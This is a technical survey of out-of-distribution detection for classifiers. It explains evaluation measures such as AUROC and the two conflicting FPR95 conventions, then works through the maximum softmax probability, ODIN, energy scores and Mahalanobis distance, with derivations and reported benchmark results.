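# Out-of-distribution detection methods: from maximum softmax probability to energy scores

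## The detection task, its measures and the softmax baseline

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A detector flags pictures that belong to none of these classes, so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. It typically computes a single score for each input and compares it with a threshold.

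The need for a detector comes from the way a classifier produces its answer. Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and give it a picture of an apple. The network computes ten raw numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit $f_k$ and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

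For three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities add up to 1 for any input and cover only the known classes. The CIFAR-10 network has no output for "none of these", so it has to classify the apple as one of its ten classes, such as bird or truck.

The network could in principle spread its probability evenly over the ten classes when given an image of an apple, but ordinary training only teaches it to tell the known classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

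Ordinary training rests on what Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for detectors, call the closed-world assumption: all test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. Image benchmarks make this concrete through the class list, so that an image is ID if it belongs to a known class and OOD if it belongs to none. By that rule a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that knows dogs, an example from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark's later version. Blur, or a change from photograph to cartoon, is a covariate shift: the look of the input changes and its correct class does not. The arrival of a new class is a semantic shift, and this is what most detectors are meant to catch. (Benchmarks also divide their OOD images into near-OOD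 sets, which resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD sets, which do not.)

A detector gives each input $x$ a detection score $S(x)$. Here, a higher score always means more in-distribution. The detector accepts $x$ if the score reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. Setting the threshold requires no OOD data. For example, one can score 1,000 ID images that the classifier did not train on and place the threshold just above the 50th lowest score, so that 950 of them pass. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose their threshold this way in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. This fixes the false-alarm rate, as long as later ID inputs resemble the 1,000 images, but the miss rate still depends on which OOD inputs the detector receives.

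### AUROC, AUPR and the two meanings of FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore reported two measures that do not depend on a choice of threshold, and it set the pattern for later tests.

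The first measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Ties count half, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) states. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it. Switching which group is called "positive" doesn't affect it either, provided the sign of the score is also flipped.

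The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, depends on which class is treated as positive. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set, so the same detector gets a different AUPR when the mix of ID and OOD inputs changes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive. Chance level was 33% in the first case and 67% in the second, so the detector beat chance by about 56 points with ID as positive and 30 points with OOD as positive.

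FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced the ODIN detector in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Liu and colleagues define it the same way for their energy score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead treat OOD inputs as positive in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, whose method trains the classifier on example outliers. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

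The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD inputs score below every ID input and the other 10 score above every ID input. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts those 10 OOD inputs, so FPR95 in the ODIN sense is 10%. To detect 95 of the 100 OOD inputs, the threshold has to be above every ID score. It then rejects every ID input, so FPR95 in the Outlier Exposure sense is 100%. The AUROC is 90% whichever class is treated as positive.

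Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers define the measure differently. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 with wide residual networks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report an average FPR95 of 34.9%, and Liu and colleagues report 51.04%. The first figure is the rate at which ID inputs are flagged as OOD, while the second is the rate at which OOD inputs are accepted as ID. The test sets also differ, so the gap doesn't show whose baseline was better.

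The field has not settled on one convention. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. *OpenOOD* treated ID as the positive class in its 2022 version and OOD as the positive class in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, treats OOD as positive but computes FPR95 at the threshold that classifies 95% of *ID* data correctly. Both versions were still in use in 2026. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), on reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to detect 95% of anomalies and measures the share of clean inputs flagged, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) measures the share of OOD inputs accepted. Anyone comparing two papers therefore has to read the definition in each. Below, unless labelled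 otherwise, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, as in ODIN.

### What a score means when OOD inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor either version of FPR95 accounts for how often OOD inputs occur, which can matter more than the choice of detector to someone who has to act on the alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%.

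| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 565 alarms, of which 70, about 12%, are correct. The 495 false alarms result from the threshold, which flags 5% of the many in-distribution inputs, and not from any weakness in the score. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the inputs were OOD, 93% of the original detector's alarms would be correct, though its FPR95 and AUROC would be unchanged.

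If FPR95 instead meant the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, the same "FPR95 of 30%" would describe a detector that catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 2,970 false alarms. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

A builder who expects OOD inputs to be rare will therefore usually want a threshold that accepts more than 95% of ID inputs, and should measure the missed OOD inputs at that threshold. At 99% acceptance, the false alarms drop to 99. FPR95 doesn't show how many of the 70 detected OOD inputs would still be caught, because it is measured at 95% acceptance.

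### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detection score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A classifier trained in the usual way processes the input once, and the score is the softmax probability of its predicted class. A low score marks the input as suspect. MSP is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on an existing classifier without retraining it. It needs no OOD examples and adds almost no computation.

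They tested it on images, text and speech, each time comparing a classifier's own test data with data from other sources. The table below shows some of their results. The last column is the average probability that the classifier gave to its predicted class on the OOD inputs.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC (%) | Mean MSP on OOD inputs (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
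| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes) | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | notMNIST typeface letters | 85 | 92 |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95 | 47 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| Newswire, part-of-speech tagging | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire, part-of-speech tagging | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

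All of these results beat chance, but they vary widely. The score did little better than chance on weblog prose, which is close in style to newswire and which Hendrycks and Gimpel mark as atypically close to the training data. The failure on digits against typeface letters is harder to excuse, because the two look quite different to a person. The 85% result there means that about one random pair in seven is ranked in the wrong order.

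The paper describes the ID examples in the comparison as the correctly classified test examples in one place and as all test examples in another. This inconsistency affects how far to trust the figures, because leaving out the misclassified examples, which tend to have low scores, would make the task easier.

The same paper also uses MSP to detect misclassified examples, a task that is easy to confuse with OOD detection because the score is the same. In this second task, every input is ID, and the goal is to find the ones the classifier got wrong. A dog that the network takes for a cat is an error to catch in this task, but in OOD detection it is an ordinary ID input, and flagging it is a false alarm. MSP did well at finding errors, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. AUROC fell across these datasets as the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 5% to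 21%.

No single score is perfect for both flagging doubtful predictions and finding new kinds of object. Li and colleagues separate label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right, from doubt about whether any of them is. They took ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given more than one correct label, such as pictures with several objects. These photographs are ID by construction, but classifiers have good reason to be unsure about them. Scores built on the classifier's uncertainty reached an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these photographs from a set of OOD images. This may not matter to a user who wants every doubtful prediction reviewed, but a user looking for new kinds of object will have to sort through many pictures of familiar ones.

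### Why a bad confidence estimate can still rank inputs

In the Gaussian noise row of the table, an MNIST classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the digits it misread. The 91% makes no sense as an estimate of the chance of being right, which seems to contradict the AUROC of 90% in the same row.

This is partly because the softmax inflates small differences. With two classes, a lead of 3 in the logits already gives a probability of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Almost any input produces some lead, so high values are common for both ID and OOD inputs, and a high value is of little use on its own. But detection only requires the two groups to score differently. If most digits score 99.9% and most noise images score around 91%, a threshold of 97% separates them well, even if both numbers are unrealistic as probabilities. The newsgroups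 row shows the reverse case, where the mean confidence on OOD documents was a modest 65% but the AUROC was only 75%, because many ID documents also had low scores.

Overconfidence does not harm MSP as long as the classifier is more overconfident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, but nothing guarantees that it will be. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

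The family consists of networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,t)$. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof then scales an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, which moves it along a ray.

1. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray contains everything between them. There are finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in one region for good.
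2. In that last region the logit of class $l$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\, v_l \cdot x + a_l$, where $v_l$ and $a_l$ are fixed. Let $k$ be the class for which $v_l \cdot x$ is largest. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
3. The softmax probability of class $k$ is therefore

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

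and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, which leaves a probability of 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, max or average pooling and a linear output layer. As stated, it does not cover the image classifiers of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It assumes that no two classes have identical vectors $v_l$ within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. "Almost any" direction excludes the rare ones in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. Dividing all logits by a fixed constant before the softmax does not help, because the largest logit's lead still grows without limit. A radial basis function network avoids the problem. Each training point adds a bump to the logits that fades with distance, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities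 become nearly equal far from all the training points.

The theorem's most important condition is that the input can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To test images, Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor required was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images on each of four datasets.

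In a further test, they reversed the ranking. On ordinary smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 82.5%, against 94.9% on real test images, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 82.7%. They then searched near each noise image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, for the version with the highest confidence. The mean confidence on noise rose to 100% after rounding and the AUROC fell to 3.5%, meaning that the detector almost always rated noise images as more familiar than real photographs.

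## Scoring inputs from the classifier's outputs: ODIN and energy

MSP reduces all the logits to one softmax probability. Two of its best-known successors, ODIN and the energy score, are designed to use more of the information in the logits. ODIN, published a year after MSP, still uses the top probability but changes the softmax temperature and the input before computing it. The energy score, from 2020, uses the logarithm of the softmax's denominator instead. Both are post-hoc methods.

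### How ODIN scores an input

ODIN has two settings, a temperature $T$ and a step size $\varepsilon$. It scores an image $x$ in four steps.

1. Run $x$ through the network, divide every logit by $T$ and apply the softmax. The probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ is

$$S(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_{\hat y}(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

2. Compute the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the top probability. Move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction to get a new image $\tilde x$.
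3. Run $\tilde x$ through the network and compute $S(\tilde x;T)$.
4. Accept $x$ if $S(\tilde x;T)$ is above the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, this is MSP. ODIN uses the altered image only for detection, and an accepted image keeps the class the network predicted for the original. This requires a second forward pass and one backward pass for the gradient. Liang and colleagues took the idea for step 2 from adversarial examples, where an attacker changes an image slightly to lower the score of its true class. ODIN instead raises the score of the class the network predicts, so it needs no label.

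### Why a high temperature and a small nudge can help

Let $\Delta_i = f_{\hat y} - f_i$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest term gives

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat y} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

At $T=1$, a class with a gap of 14 adds less than a millionth to the sum, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest rivals. When $T$ is large, $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ is close to $1-\Delta_i/T$, and every gap counts in proportion to its size. With $N$ classes, the score becomes

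$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - (N-1)\,U_1/T}, \qquad U_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i$$

The order of the scores then depends only on $U_1$, the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for ID images.

Liang and colleagues also found that the gaps between the largest logit and the others are less even on ID images. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the one for "dog", while those for "car" and "truck" were far below. On an OOD image, the logits below the largest were close together. At $T=1$ the high "cat" logit lowers the dog image's score, even though it is a sign that the image is ID. A high temperature removes most of this effect. The benefit levels off above about $T=100$, and they prove that without the input perturbation the detection error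 approaches a constant as $T$ grows.

One can also compute $U_1$ directly, without the softmax. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* and call the method LogitGap. They also propose a version that averages over only the highest logits, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD images and add noise.

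The nudge works through the slope of the score. To first order, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the favourable direction changes the log score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes:

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

If an ID image and an OOD image start with equal scores and the ID image has the larger gradient, the nudge separates their scores. Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients for CIFAR-10 images than for images from most of their OOD sets, but no theorem guarantees this difference. When the OOD images were patches cropped from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the best $\varepsilon$ was zero for all three networks they trained on CIFAR-10. An $\varepsilon$ that is too large makes detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer holds.

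### What ODIN achieved, and with what tuning

The table gives results for DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes. Liang and colleagues either cropped the photographs or shrank them to the size of CIFAR images.

| Known classes | OOD images | FPR95, MSP (%) | FPR95, ODIN (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) | AUROC, ODIN (%) |
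|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |

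The drop from 34.7% to 4.3% is the paper's main result. The last row is closer to what many users need, which is to detect a new class in the same kind of picture, and there ODIN barely improved on MSP. The best temperature in that test was 1, so flattening the softmax didn't help. Liang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a red pepper from the held-out classes. The network's outputs for it closely resembled its outputs for an apple, a class it knew, and rescaling similar outputs can't separate them by much.

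The gains also depended on the network. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 against cropped TinyImageNet fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang and colleagues used OOD images to tune the settings behind all these figures. For each OOD set, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested on the remaining images. This isn't possible without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like. They also tuned on one OOD set and tested on another. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, most choices of tuning set gave the same FPR95 of 7.5% on shrunk TinyImageNet, but tuning on cropped LSUN gave 14.9%. Both are far below MSP's 40.7%, so on these sets the exact settings mattered less than using ODIN at all.

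### The energy score

The energy score has no settings to tune. It comes from energy-based models, which give each pairing of an input $x$ and a label $y$ a number $E(x,y)$, the energy, that is low when the two fit together. A formula from physics, the Gibbs distribution, turns energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

Setting $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$ makes this identical to the softmax with temperature $T$, so one can read any softmax classifier as an energy-based model. The denominator adds up the evidence for all classes, and its logarithm gives the free energy of the input, $E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$. Liu and colleagues use minus the free energy as the detection score. At $T=1$ it is

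$$-E(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

This log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the top logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Computing it takes one forward pass.

Taking the logarithm of the top softmax probability shows how energy relates to MSP:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The logarithm of MSP is therefore the top logit minus the energy score. Both the logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID inputs, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the difference between ID and OOD. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The classifier's top probability was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for the SVHN picture, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

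### One pair of inputs, three scores

Consider a made-up classifier with three classes. An ID input has logits (8, 4, −6) and an OOD input has logits (6, 1, 1).

| Score | ID input | OOD input | Ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MSP | 0.982 | 0.987 | wrong |
| Top probability at $T=1000$, no nudge | 0.3353 | 0.3344 | right |
| Energy score at $T=1$ | 8.02 | 6.01 | right |

MSP ranks the pair wrongly because the ID input has a rival logit only 4 below its top logit, while both rivals of the OOD input are 5 below. At $T=1000$, the ranking depends on the average gap, which is 9 for the ID input and 5 for the OOD input. The two probabilities differ only in the third decimal place, but a threshold can still separate them if the software keeps enough digits. Energy ranks the pair correctly because the ID input's top logit is higher.

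A high temperature makes the energy score less effective. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 rose as $T$ increased from 1 to 1,000, and they recommend $T=1$. The earlier approximation explains this, because for large $T$ the energy score approaches a constant plus the *average* logit. Liang, Hou and colleagues observe that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits. In the example, the averages are 2 for the ID input and 2.67 for the OOD input, so energy would rank the pair wrongly at $T=1000$.

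### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues compared the scores on wide residual networks and averaged the results over six OOD sets: textures, house numbers, Places365 scenes, cropped LSUN scenes, shrunk LSUN scenes, and iSUN scenes. The Mahalanobis score in the table measures how far an input is from the training classes in the network's internal features.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC (%) |
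|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 51.0 | 90.9 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| ODIN | 35.7 | 91.1 | 74.6 | 77.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1 | 93.3 | 54.0 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 33.0 | 91.9 | 73.6 | 79.6 |

Energy had the lowest FPR95 on CIFAR-10, 18 points below MSP, but AUROC rose by only one point. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers and from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures, although FPR95 improved on both. Because FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold while AUROC covers all thresholds, energy must have done worse than MSP at some other thresholds on these two sets. A user who can tolerate rejecting more than 5% of ID inputs might therefore be better off with MSP on such data.

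On CIFAR-100, energy improved on MSP by 6.8 points, and about three quarters of that came from cropped LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.5% to 35.3%. The average gain on the other five sets was about 2 points, and energy was slightly worse than MSP on house numbers. Mahalanobis distance was almost 20 points better than energy on average.

Later tests show that the ranking of output-based scores depends on the network and the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared MSP, energy and the plain top logit on three ImageNet-style architectures (ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and Swin Transformer) and found a different order on each. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) report that, on an ImageNet classifier, energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on far-OOD images (38% against 51%) but a higher one on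 a near-OOD set (61% against 57%).

### Does energy follow the density of the inputs?

Liu and colleagues attribute energy's advantage to density, which is how common inputs like $x$ are in the training distribution. They call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs", and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the claim. If the claim held, a threshold on energy would flag the inputs rarest under the training distribution.

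Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the derivation. Treat $e^{f_y(x)}$ as an unnormalised joint probability of the input and the label. Summing over labels and dividing by the total $Z$ over all possible inputs gives a density for $x$ alone:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p_\theta(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

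$Z$ is the same for every input, so ranking by energy and ranking by $p_\theta$ give the same order. But $p_\theta$ is a density constructed from the logits, and nothing in the derivation connects it to the distribution that produced the training images.

In the three-logit example, subtracting 4 from every logit of the ID input gives (4, 0, −10). The gaps between logits stay the same, so MSP is still 0.982 and the top probability at $T=1000$ is still 0.3353. But the energy score falls from 8.02 to 4.02, below the OOD input's 6.01, so it ranks the pair wrongly. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, doesn't change either, because it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Adding a different constant to the logits of each input could therefore produce almost any energy scores without changing the classifier's predictions or loss. This means that minimising cross-entropy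 cannot by itself make energy match density.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues had already pointed out this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), when they proposed interpreting a classifier's logits as a density. They did not expect ordinary training to remove it, so they added a second training objective that fits $p_\theta(x)$ to the data.

Yixuan Li, a co-author of both the ODIN and the energy papers, has since co-written two analyses that reject the general claim. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, study data from Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes, for which the true density is known. For example, if two equally common classes in one dimension have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, a one-layer network with logits $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$ gives exactly the right class probabilities everywhere.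 Yet its energy score is about 2 at $x=2$, the centre of a class, and about 18 at $x=10$, where the true density is tens of trillions of times lower, so the score ranks a remote outlier as more familiar than a typical input. Burapacheep and Li likewise conclude that the energy of an ordinary classifier need not reflect the log-likelihood.

Liu and colleagues also have an argument from the training process. For a training image with label $y$, a gradient step on the loss raises the correct logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability $p_j$. The energy score depends mostly on the largest logit, which is usually the correct one, so training should raise the energy score of ID inputs. This holds up if the step acts directly on the logits. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ changes the energy score by

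$$\eta\,\Big(p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

which is never negative when the correct class is already the top prediction. The argument explains why training images end up with high energy scores. It doesn't show that the scores follow density, since the increase depends on the class probabilities and not on how common the image is, and it leaves open what happens to OOD inputs, whose logits may rise as well.

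The way networks are trained also makes the arbitrary shifts in the example less likely in practice. As *The Z-loss* (2016) notes, the gradients of cross-entropy over the logits sum to zero, so a step that raises the correct logit lowers the others by the same total. With a linear last layer and plain gradient descent, the sum of the classes' weight vectors therefore keeps its initial value, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it towards zero. The average logit then tends to stay small for every input. If it were exactly zero, the energy score would equal minus the average of the log probabilities, and would add no information to the full softmax output. It would also be close to a multiple of ODIN's average gap $U_1$ when one logit dominates, which may be part of why the two methods had similar results on CIFAR. Energy's usefulness would then depend on how the network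 was trained, and energy could stop being useful for a network trained differently.

It isn't clear that a score closer to the true density would detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Morteza and Li built one by fitting Gaussians to the network's features. Its average FPR95 was much lower than energy's on CIFAR-100, 57.0% against 73.6%, but higher on CIFAR-10, 37.2% against 33.0%. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their model to fit a density, but that density reached an AUROC of only 67% at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, while the same model's MSP reached 89%. Burapacheep and Li got better results by training the classifier so that its features lie on a sphere, where log-sum-exp matches the density of the features under their model. On ImageNet their far-OOD FPR95 was 15%, against energy's 38%, but the two figures come from differently trained networks, so the difference can't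 be attributed to the better density alone.

*TriScore* (2026) makes a smaller correction that requires no retraining. It subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing energy, because some classes have consistently larger logits. This removes fixed differences between classes but not shifts that vary between inputs.

Adjusting the logits cannot recover information that the last layer has discarded. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, point out that the last layer usually maps many features to fewer classes. A network with 512 features and 10 classes has at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. An OOD input that differs from an ID input only along these directions gets exactly the same energy score and MSP. *CORE* (2026) applies this to near-OOD images, which can produce confident logits and so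 go undetected by every score that uses only logits, even if their features differ from those of the training images.

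## Using training features or outlier examples: Mahalanobis distance and Outlier Exposure

A detector that uses only the logits misses any difference that the last layer discards. The Mahalanobis method instead compares an input's features, which are the numbers the network computes just before the logits, with those of the training images, and it requires no retraining. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning retrain the network on example outliers so that its outputs differ for unfamiliar inputs.

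### How the Mahalanobis score works

Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Its basic form has four steps, and the first three run only once.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector $f(x)$ of each.
2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
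3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

4. Score a new input by minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = -\min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales distance in each direction by how much the training features vary along it. For example, a hypothetical network has two features and two classes, with class means (0, 0) and (10, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

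| Input's features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 |

The first input is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, which is common among training images. The second is 4 standard deviations away in a direction where training images hardly vary, so it has the larger Mahalanobis distance and counts as more unusual.

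All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because a single class may have too little data to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors of 512 features has no inverse. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, so a softmax classifier can work without its features being Gaussian.

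The full method adds two steps. The first is an input nudge like ODIN's, except that it moves the pixels in the direction that raises $M(x)$. The second repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, each with its own means, covariance and nudge, and adds up the scores $M_\ell$ with weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(\hat x_\ell), \qquad \hat x_\ell = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M_\ell(x)\big)$$

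The weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate ID images from negative examples. The full method is therefore slower than the plain one and needs a source of negative examples.

### What the extra steps add, and what they cost in tuning data

Lee and colleagues measured how much each step contributed, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. The table gives 100% minus FPR95, the share of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

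| Score | OOD detected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with nudge | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The plain score performs better than MSP but much worse than ODIN. Either addition alone raises it above ODIN, and using both adds only four or five more points.

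These figures depend on tuning with images of house numbers. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues held out 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, which they used to choose the step size and train the logistic regression that weights the layers. Because its negative examples are OOD images, the logistic regression is in part a classifier for that particular kind of OOD image. They then repeated the test without real OOD images, using as negative examples adversarial images made from ID images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

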